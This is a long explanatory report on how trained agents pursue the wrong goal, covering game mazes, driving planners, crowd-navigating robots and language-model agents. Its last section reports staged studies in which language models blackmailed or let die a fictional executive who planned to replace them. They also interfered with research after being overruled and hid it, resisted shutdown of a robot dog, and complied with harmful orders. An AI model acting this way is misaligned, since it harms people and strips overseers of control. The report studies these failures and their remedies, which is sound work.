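Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 0.05 points for each second it takes and loses 20 for hitting someone. A clear run takes 20 seconds, and steering round a person adds eight. In the simulator, the person on the path stays put in one run in 1,000.

| Policy | Regret if the person steps aside | Regret if the person stays | Average regret in training | Worst regret |
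|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives briskly on | 9 − 9 = 0 | 8.6 − (−11) = 19.6 | 0.02 | 19.6 |
| Adds 20 seconds of caution near anyone | 9 − 8 = 1 | 8.6 − 7.6 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steers round only if the person stays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last policy is best by either standard. But training that maximises the average score could easily stop at the first policy, which is only 0.02 points from perfect, and it would rank the overcautious robot far below the dangerous one. Minimax regret training, which minimises the worst regret, ranks the overcautious robot higher. In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps selecting levels where the agent's regret is high, so a robot that drives into people who stay put would soon train almost entirely on levels where that happens.

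The adversary looks for high regret instead of low scores because some levels are impossible. If the gate is locked, every robot scores badly, so regret is zero and there is nothing to learn. An adversary that looked only for low scores could fill training with levels where the gate is locked.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst regret in any level is within ε of the minimum, its average score will be within ε of the best possible after any change in the mix of levels. A policy that can see everything about a level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the minimum worst regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average in any mix.

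The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Every situation the robot meets in use must be one that the adversary can select in training.
- The reward must be correct in those situations, including the rare ones.
- The policy must be able to see which situation it is in. If it can't, the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.
- The adversary must find the worst levels. If it falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

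Version C fails the third condition, because a robot that does not register its owner cannot respond to them.

In experiments, the practical versions of the method helped but did not match the theorem. On a new version of the cheese maze, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10 per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. With regret-based training, 1 per cent was enough, and some regret-based methods needed less. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, ordinary training needed the cheese to be off the dish in only about 1 per cent of levels. The strongest combination of methods worked in all three games at every share of such levels above zero that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

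That combination used a program that solved each maze exactly to calculate the best possible score, which nobody can do for a street. The more realistic version estimates regret as the agent's best score so far in a level minus its recent average there. In the keys-and-chests game, agents rarely achieved a high score by luck in the revealing levels, so the estimate was misleading, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. A robot could have the same problem. If it has never got round a person who stays put, its best score in that situation is the score for a collision, so its estimated regret is close to zero.

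The simulator must be able to produce a kneeling owner, even if its designers do not know that kneeling owners are a problem. When revealing levels never came up, an adversary that could only replay earlier levels had none to replay. An adversary that could edit levels sometimes prevented the failure even then, provided that its edits could create revealing levels. In a simulator that represents people as moving discs, edits might produce a dangerous case in which a disc stops, but never one in which a person kneels.

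### Keeping more than one goal in play

Armstrong and colleagues let an agent work out after training that its reward was ambiguous, instead of adding levels that reveal the ambiguity to the original training. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. The agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, without reward, and saved what it saw. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

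The agent can then act on the average of the two, or a person can look at a typical high-scoring picture for each and choose the right one. That choice is a single bit of information. Armstrong and colleagues measured how often each kind of agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
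| Average of the two reward functions | 65.42% |
| Reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The last agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, but it also went back for a coin it had passed. That behaviour is better evidence than the percentage is that it had learned the intended goal. The paper tests the algorithm on only one game, and because the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers cannot easily check how much of the gain depends on its details.

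In version B, the two candidate goals might be "reach the door" and "reach the door without hitting anyone". Suppose pushing past the owner scores 9 under the first and −11 under the second, while waiting scores 7 under both. Pushing averages −1 and waiting averages 7, so a robot that is unsure which goal is right would wait, without needing a person to settle the question first.

This doesn't require anyone to predict the case of the kneeling owner, but the new recordings must include someone who stays in the way. The CoinRun agent could collect its recordings by moving around clumsily. That would be unacceptable on a real front path, so a human driver would have to collect the robot's recordings. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the robot's designers already have the correct reward formula. If the recordings show who was hit and who wasn't, the designers could score them directly, without guessing.

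### Asking a language model what could go wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to predict how an agent trained to find cheese in a maze might fail elsewhere. They trained the agent for two thirds of the planned time, then showed the model some of the agent's runs. In 80 per cent of their queries, the model's responses noted that the cheese and its location always went together.

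They next ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and asked the model to compare 1,800 pairs of runs. The model tended to pick whichever run it was shown second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They built a new reward function from these preferences and used it for the rest of the agent's training.

The model was much better at judging paths through a maze than at finding them. It was right 77 per cent of the time about whether a path reached the cheese, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But it solved only 10 per cent of the mazes it attempted, and the ones it solved all needed three moves or fewer. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks.

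Even a better judge would not remove the main limit, which is that no reward function can reward one goal over another if both produce the same behaviour in training. Nait El Barj and Sautory deliberately finished the training in the original mazes, to represent cases where designers cannot change the training environment. They tried ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear. The new reward improved the agent's test score for seven sizes and made no difference for the other three, including the smallest, where the cheese was always in the same spot and going to it was the same behaviour as going to the corner. In version B, a language model could write an excellent reward for treating stationary people well, but it would change nothing if the robot went on training only among people who step aside.

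The model's first answer may therefore be more useful than its rewards. If the designers asked a language model how a robot might fail outside its simulator, the answer could well include people who are kneeling, asleep or deaf, even if the designers had not thought of them. But it would also include much else. One published answer about the maze lists eight possible weaknesses, only one of which is the location of the cheese. The designers would still have to test the suggestions and add the important ones to the simulator.

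### Reading the policy

Engineers could also look for the proxy goal in the policy itself if it were in a form they could read, such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. Engineers usually train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may behave differently from the network. SYMPOL, a method introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) and described in Marton's *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trains the tree directly, so engineers read the same policy the agent runs.

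Marton tried it on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The goal and the lava never moved during training, and the agent solved the grid every time. But its tree showed that it had learned little more than to follow the wall, by keeping an empty square on its left, and to avoid stepping into lava. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After Marton retrained the agent with random positions, the new tree identified the goal, and the agent solved the altered grids.

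Marton presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck isn't clearly pursuing a goal, and by the 2022 definitions it might count as a capability failure. Still, the example shows that a reader can spot a missing question before the agent fails. On the front path, that question might be whether the person ahead has moved. An engineer could notice it without picturing a kneeling owner, since a robot should obviously check.

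Trees of this kind are practical only for fairly simple policies. They grow exponentially with the number of questions in a row, and Marton acknowledges that they are poorly suited to images. In a simulated moon-landing task, the SYMPOL tree averaged −57 points and a neural network averaged 241. A tree might be enough for the driving decisions of a robot like Liu and colleagues', which receives people's positions as a short list of numbers. The vision software that supplies those positions would still be a neural network, so engineers could not find the fault in version C by reading the tree. If they did identify version B that way, they would still have to retrain the robot among people who stay where they are.

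## Experiments: simulated cars and robots around people

The game-playing agents learned from reward, but many self-driving systems learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert driver, then train a network to predict the expert's action from the camera and instrument readings at that moment. There is no reward formula to get wrong, and the expert's actions are usually good, but the network can learn to rely on anything that accompanies those actions, even if it wasn't the expert's reason for them.

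### Copying a symptom of braking

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that show the dashboard can predict most braking from the light, without using its view of the road. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only after it has braked, so nothing prompts it to start braking. A network trained on the same recordings with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake when it sees a pedestrian.

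The car example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, networks given this information predicted the expert's moves better on unfamiliar recordings but scored lower when they played. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not. When the two networks drove, however, the first went only about 54 per cent as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because a network that can infer its last action tends to repeat it.

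The car that relies on its brake light makes an imitation error rather than misgeneralising a goal. One fixed rule, "brake when the light is on", explains its failure, so by Orseau and colleagues' comparison it is better described as a device than as an agent. An engineer could check whether the car is following the light by switching the light on when the road is empty and seeing if the car brakes. To a bystander, the car would still look like the robot in version B, because it steers well and drives into someone in plain view. The error also has a similar origin to goal misgeneralisation. The expert the car learned from did nothing wrong, but two rules fitted the training about equally well, and the network learned the wrong one.

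### Cars that stay stopped

A related failure appeared in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A network trained on recorded driving may stop a car and never start it again. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and is recorded at ten frames per second, it stays still in 299 of the 300 frames. A network that learns "if the car is stopped, keep it stopped" therefore makes only one mistake on that recording.

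Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of expert driving, and more trips failed this way as the data grew. Ten hours gave the best results in most conditions, because the extra recordings mostly repeated common behaviour.

They also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, to make it depend less on the speedometer. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a later design that almost eliminated failures from running out of time, though a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights.

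This too is an imitation error, because a car that never moves is not competently pursuing another goal. The fault would be fairly safe on the front path, where the robot would stop at the gate and hurt nobody. A different result from Codevilla and colleagues is more worrying. They compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds. One crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often because it kept stopping when there was no danger.

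Researchers still have no general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews failures of this kind and notes that each has needed its own fix, with no evidence that a fix for one works for another. The more general remedy is to keep asking an expert what to do in the situations the network gets into, which is expensive.

### Shortcuts in current driving systems

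Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (*PlanT 2.0*, 2025) looked for shortcuts in one of the best planners for the CARLA driving simulator. The planner succeeded on 83.8 per cent of the 220 short routes in the Bench2Drive test. It receives a list of nearby objects and their positions instead of camera images, so poor vision could not explain its mistakes, and the researchers could move one object at a time to see what changed.

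The planner had learned to use the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear. The expert it imitated steered out to pass an obstacle only when there was no oncoming traffic, so continuing was almost always safe once the car had turned. Gerstenecker and colleagues manually rotated the car while traffic was approaching. At about 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. Once the car had begun to pass an obstacle, the planner continued the manoeuvre without reassessing whether it was safe.

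This is the closest of these driving failures to version B. The expert's driving was correct, the oncoming cars were in the planner's input, and the planner waited for them when its car was pointing straight ahead. Adding shifted and rotated cars to the training reduced the problem, which suggests that the planner was capable of the right behaviour in Shah and colleagues' sense. But its behaviour also fits a short fixed rule, "if at an angle, drive on", so the case for describing the planner as an agent with its own goal is weak. The rotation test measured planned speeds, so it does not show how often the fault would cause a crash.

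The planner's other faults look more like ordinary imitation errors. It swerved around roadworks even after the researchers moved them to the opposite lane. It also reacted to the traffic cones but not to the warning sign, so it did not avoid the obstacle when the researchers removed the cones.

The recordings contained no crashes, so the planner had no example of what to do after one, and it often kept accelerating. A delivery robot with this fault could knock its owner over and carry on to the door, just as the robot in version B does. An investigator should therefore not treat the rest of the journey as evidence that the robot had a goal.

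Camera-based systems are harder to examine in this way. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, SparseDrive, on 81 moments from recorded drives. They deleted the detected road users from its internal list one at a time and measured how much the planned path changed. Road users that could affect the car, judging by their position and movement, had 9.5 times as much influence on average as those that could not. SparseDrive therefore relied mostly on relevant road users, but in individual frames an irrelevant one sometimes changed the plan as much as a relevant one.

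A high test score may not reveal such lapses. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives through the same place. The planner still received its own speed and acceleration, but no information about the current traffic. On NAVSIM, a test based on recorded drives, it scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the same design with cameras and 94.8 for a human driver.

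In NAVSIM's first version, the planner produces a single four-second plan. If the recorded driver was about to stop for someone, the car has often begun to brake when the test starts, so its speed and acceleration reveal much of the correct plan. In Bench2Drive, the car starts from a standstill and drives a whole route. The planner succeeded on 9.5 per cent of these routes without cameras and 30.5 per cent with them. The experiment shows that a high NAVSIM score is poor evidence that a car would react to a person in its way, though it does not show that camera-based planners ignore traffic.

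Some newer systems add a model that handles both images and language, and they score better in simulators. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether the higher scores come from a better understanding of causes or from new shortcuts in the language.

### Training with a limit on harm

A network trained to imitate an expert copies the expert's balance between speed and safety, but in reinforcement learning the designers have to choose one. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated obstacle courses, was an early attempt to measure the effect of that choice. In its announcement, OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Trip earnings can outweigh a fixed fine, just as delay outweighed the penalty on the front path. OpenAI therefore recommended constrained reinforcement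 learning, in which engineers choose an acceptable collision rate and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual version, the Lagrangian method, as

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(θ) − λ (J_c(θ) − d).

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, J_r is its average reward per episode, J_c is its average number of unsafe moments, and d is the limit on J_c. The penalty λ rises while J_c is above d and falls while it is below.

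In the experiments, the limit d was 25 unsafe moments per 1,000-step episode. This limit applies to the average across episodes, so a policy can meet it and still have an occasional terrible episode. It is therefore not a hard constraint in the sense used earlier. The obstacles included fragile vases and moving objects, but no people.

Across 18 courses, agents trained with the limit exceeded it by about 97 per cent less than agents trained on reward alone, but earned 24 per cent as much reward. They kept 35 per cent of the reward on courses with less to avoid and 13 per cent on courses with more. A four-legged robot trained with the limit kept almost none.

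Ray and colleagues did not test a fixed penalty, and they measured reward instead of completed tasks. *TRACE* (2026) provides the missing comparison for a robot following a moving target. The robot's reward included a penalty for collisions in every run, and some runs also had a Lagrangian limit of 10 per cent on the collision rate.

| Task | Safety in training | Task result | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
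| Obstacle courses | None | 100% of reward | 100% of excess over the limit |
| Obstacle courses | Limit | 24% of reward | 2.6% of excess over the limit |
| Following a target | Penalty | 43.99% success | 13.78% collision rate |
| Following a target | Penalty and limit | 12.70% success | 28.67% collision rate |

In the second task, the limit made both results worse. The comparison shows that setting a maximum collision rate doesn't guarantee that the trained system will stay within it. We can't conclude that limits fail in general, because the collision rates varied widely between the five runs and training lasted only 200 episodes.

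Safety limits do not always reduce performance this much. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while almost never exceeding its limits on body tilt, and it walked as fast as a robot with no limits. Staying level probably helps a robot walk, whereas avoiding people often means taking a longer route.

Another approach is a safety filter, a separate component that replaces dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested filters on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The filters eliminated or greatly reduced violations, and agents with filters performed at least as well as agents trained under constraints. Like penalties and limits, a filter would not help in version C.

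The Lagrangian method has a particular weakness in version B, because it could remove the additional penalty before the robot ever meets someone who stays put. In *TRACE*, this penalty started at 5 and changed after each round of training by 20 times the difference between the collision rate and the limit of 0.10. If everyone steps aside in training, the collision rate is zero, which meets the limit, so the penalty falls by 2 each round, from 5 to 3 to 1 and then to zero.

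Raising a fixed penalty may not help either. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes agents trained with obstacles of one size and tested with others. Increasing the collision penalty 25-fold did not make them keep further away. With obstacles 5.5 centimetres in radius, only one of ten agents trained with the larger penalty still avoided them safely at least half the time, compared with one of 30 trained with the original penalty. A larger penalty has little effect on an agent that already avoids every collision in training. Agents did keep a safety margin when the reward also depended on distance from the obstacle, presumably because near misses then affected the score too.

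### The freezing robot

A robot can also be too cautious to reach its destination. Suppose a path is two metres wide and someone is walking down the middle at up to a metre per second. One second from now, they could be anywhere across its width. A robot that avoids every place where a person might be has no route left, so it stops, even if the person is about to step aside. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

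Some researchers measure freezing by counting the trips that run out of time. Others record the share of time the robot is stationary, as in *HiCrowd* (2026). *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) also separates safe successes, in which the robot arrives without touching anyone, from unsafe ones, in which it arrives after at least one collision. The robot in version B achieves an unsafe success, which would count as a full success in a test that measured only completed deliveries.

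In moderately crowded spaces, safer robots can also complete more trips. *SoNIC* (2024) describes a robot that learned to stay out of buffer zones around pedestrians. Its success rate was 11.67 per cent higher than that of an earlier learned method, and it reduced collisions by a factor of 4.51 and intrusions by a factor of 2.83. The earlier robot let people surround it until a collision was almost inevitable, whereas the new one moved out of the crowd early. Limiting the collision rate directly brought no such improvement. Part of the gain in success comes from the scoring, because tests like this usually count a collision as a failed trip.

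The conflict between safety and progress becomes clearer as space runs out. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot crossed a simulated factory with up to 50 people walking around. With ten, it kept about a metre away from everyone and hit nobody. Above roughly 20, it could no longer find a route that stayed 1.2 metres from people, so instead of freezing it made many small intrusions into their space, passing much closer to them. Even with 50 people, it spent less than 2 per cent of the time at the closest distances, called the intimate zone.

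How much risk a robot will take to avoid freezing depends partly on its reward. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) describes a robot that gains 5 points for arriving and loses 5 for a collision. If those were the only rewards, a robot choosing between never arriving and risking a collision would take the risk whenever it estimated the chance of a collision at below 50 per cent. In simulation, the trained robot reached its goal in 92.6 per cent of trips and hit a pedestrian in 3.7 per cent.

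### How tests score caution and harm

Designers also make a trade-off when they choose between finished systems by their test scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive's main score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A car that stops permanently behind a person 40 per cent of the way through the route therefore scores 40, while one that hits the person and finishes the route scores 50. Some researchers also apply a factor of 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Two such infractions multiply the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

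This score is used to rank systems and may not be their training reward. But a company that released whichever system scored highest would repeat the mistake in version A. Bench2Drive's success rate is a better guide to safety because it counts only routes completed without an infraction.

A car can also score well by standing still. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car was stationary, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight systems. A corrected version of the score reduced the correlation to 0.06. Low harm figures should also be checked for this problem. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the safety cost on one difficult course largely followed how far the agent had travelled, so an agent could look safer by covering less ground.

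### Simulated people follow scripts

As with games, researchers can run a driving or crowd simulator as often as they like. *TASC* (2026) uses 10,000 episodes for each crowd size, which makes its rates accurate to within one percentage point, but only for pedestrians who behave like the simulated ones.

A system can even learn to anticipate a scripted test. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the approaching vehicle. The planner that Gerstenecker and colleagues studied learned to slow down before the parked car moved, apparently because it recognised the arrangement of vehicles. But the script used the approaching vehicle's speed to time the parked car's exit, so braking early delayed that exit. When the vehicle was within six metres of the parked car, a distance at which the parked car had always pulled out during training, the planner set a speed of 36 kilometres an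 hour and caused a collision.

Another script makes CARLA's pedestrians wait at the roadside until a car comes close. If the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian, neither would move, so Gerstenecker and colleagues included only moving pedestrians in the planner's input. That was sensible in the simulator, but a robot with the same input would have no information about an owner kneeling motionless on the path. It would fail much as in version C even if its cameras and vision software worked perfectly, and more trials with the same scripts would not reveal the problem.

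The script that simulated pedestrians follow can also push a robot towards freezing or aggression. In some of the *HiCrowd* tests, pedestrians react to the robot because they follow a fixed rule for avoiding collisions. Pedestrians who always make room can produce the robot in version B. In ghost mode they never make room, which may produce a robot that hesitates in crowds where real people would let it through.

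*Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) reports on a real-world trial in which a robot travelled 6.73 kilometres among people in just under two hours. A human operator had to take over about once every nine minutes indoors and once every 83 seconds on the pavement. The researchers think this was because the robot could not detect downward steps and sometimes tried to drive off the pavement. A crowd simulator with a flat floor would not have revealed that fault, even if its simulated people were realistic.

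## Experiments: language models acting as agents

The robot that Liu and colleagues describe receives people's positions as a list of numbers and has no representation of an owner, an injury or an off switch. A large language model has learned about all three from text and images. Given a camera picture and an instruction, it can plan an errand, recognise the person on the path as the robot's owner and work out that waiting would delay the parcel. This knowledge should help it avoid hurting people, but it also allows a different failure, in which the model identifies someone as an obstacle to its task and acts against them for that reason.

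Language models already do the planning for some robots. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement used by companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind, in which a language model, the orchestrator, decides what to do next and a separate model, the executor, turns each decision into movements. Language models also act as software agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by reading and sending email. Most experiments on how language models treat a person who is in the way use software agents, because a fictional email account is cheap and nobody gets hurt.

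### Passing the butter

Sharrock and colleagues tested orchestrators on a real robot, a small wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The robot was simple enough to need no executor. The language model chose from a short list of actions, such as driving a given distance, taking a photograph or going to a point on a map. Each model made five attempts at each of six tasks based on delivering butter. Three people also did the tasks by remote control, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

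| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
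| Complete the whole errand | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Three other models averaged between 7 and 27 per cent. One of them, Gemini ER 1.5, had extra training for robotics but still did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five attempts per task are too few to rank the models. These were the leading models of 2025, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed reasoning about physical space among the weaknesses of general-purpose AI.

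The failures to wait are the most relevant to the front path. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and set off for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. The robot's standing instructions may be partly to blame for what looks like indifference to the user. They said that the office was very busy and that the robot should ask questions only if a task required it, which a model could reasonably have read as a reason not to ask for confirmation.

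An accident on some stairs is a clearer case of capability failure. In early tests, the models tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. After that, they tried to avoid stairs but often failed to recognise them. Once, a model drove closer to photograph the stairs so it could warn people about them, and steered so badly that the robot went over the edge. The model's goal was good, but the robot would have fallen on anyone standing below.

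### Orders to do harm

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether planners built on language models would refuse dangerous instructions. It used 750 tasks in a simulated home, some safe and others hazardous to people or property. When the hazardous instructions were detailed, the most cautious system refused only 10 per cent of them, and changing the language model made little difference.

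In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models which tasks would be acceptable for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and several approved taking away a user's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the rates are out of date. But the mobility aid example shows how a robot can injure the person it is supposed to serve by following an order that sounds like tidying up.

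*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure harmful compliance and finds that newer models can still be inconsistent about it. In one of its fictional scenarios, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors about a payment to himself, although it had seen the records. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run of the scenario, it noticed the problem and refused to send the misleading notice.

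The incident on the front path is closer to what Lynch and colleagues call agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own motivation against its user's instructions. Harmful compliance could explain a robot that hurts its owner on somebody else's orders, but nobody ordered any harm in this case.

### A staged choice between a goal and a life

The term comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers put 16 language models in charge of email at fictional companies. The models came from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself (TechTalks, *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment*, 2025).

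In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests. It learned from the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

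The researchers varied two pressures separately: a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, and a threat to replace the model. Either pressure alone could produce harmful behaviour. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the models behaved ethically when the researchers removed both pressures. The models had therefore not simply learned to blackmail people whenever they could.

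Another scenario was closer to a robot that hurts someone to finish a task. The executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and a lethal temperature. An automatic alert would bring help, but the model could cancel it. The model had been told that this option was for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs, leaving the fictional executive to die.

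The models could tell that a person was in danger, so this was not version C of the accident. Sometimes they also saw that their behaviour was wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model that was about to blackmail the executive. The model acknowledged that this could count as blackmail, called the situation "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because the stakes were high. Russell's coffee robot reasons in a similar way, though these models had also been trained in how to behave.

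Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and the researchers agreed, calling the server-room case extremely contrived. The researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless ways for a model to achieve its goal. They also acknowledged that the emails placed all the important facts close together, which might have prompted the models to use them. They knew of no such behaviour in real use, but argued that developers should look for failures like these before giving models more authority and less supervision.

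That defence justifies running the tests, but the rates don't indicate how often a real agent would do such things. A model might also treat the scenario as fiction. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it classed the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it classed it as a test. This makes it harder to argue that the model misbehaved only because it took the scenario for a test. But a model that classes a scenario as real may still be following the conventions of a thriller, and a scenario in which an owner is weeding a path would resemble a thriller much less.

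Lynch and colleagues ran new scenarios on newer models in 2026. In one, a research team had overruled a model's objections to an experiment and asked it to continue. Each of 12 models went through this scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once. The other ten models never hid an action, but each interfered openly at least twice. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly on two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

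Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test more often than any other model, in 12 of 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. This difference is too small to show whether suspicion affected how often it did so. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so this difficulty is likely to grow.

In early 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* described a language model that controlled a robot dog and sometimes acted to stop a person from shutting it down. In simulation, it sometimes did this even after explicit instructions to allow shutdown. A rival explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. A model told to finish a task, but not clearly told which order comes first, may treat the shutdown as another obstacle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google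 DeepMind, found support for this in 2025 using an earlier software version of the test. The models stopped resisting once they were told that shutdown took priority over the task.

If the same is true of the robot dog, the fault was in its instructions, as in version A. The robot in the off-switch game lets its owner switch it off because it is uncertain about the owner's preferences, whereas a model ordered to complete a task may act as if the order fully specified them. For a household robot, the cheapest precaution would be a switch that cuts power to the motors without involving the model.

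### Why the safety training did not carry over

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had behaved so badly. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the models' safety training, rather than accidental rewards for such behaviour in that training or a side effect of training in other skills. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. When the model had to act by itself through an email account, it seems to have fallen back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

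This explanation resembles version B. The model kept its skills in the new situation but not the restraint it had learned in conversations. Its safety training never involved tools, just as the coin's position never changed in CoinRun training. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the model had received its goal in its instructions. Training had not taught it which limits still applied while it pursued that goal.

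The obvious fix was to train the model on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using three staged tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
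|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also explained the reasons for it worked much better. The last set did as well as the largest with one twenty-eighth as much text, although its examples showed the AI only giving advice and never having to act. A model wrote the advice and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this revision, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent, close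 to its original rate.

Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories in which AI characters behave well, also improved behaviour in situations unlike the training material. In one experiment it reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though few of the stories involved a similar situation. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations helped too, even though the model did not need the tools. Variety had also helped the maze agents, but only when the researchers varied the feature that mattered, whereas some of the most effective examples for the language models looked very different from the tests.

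Anthropic's shorter post about this work, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. However, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate therefore exaggerated how much its behaviour had improved. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have that training, so its perfect score is better evidence of improvement.

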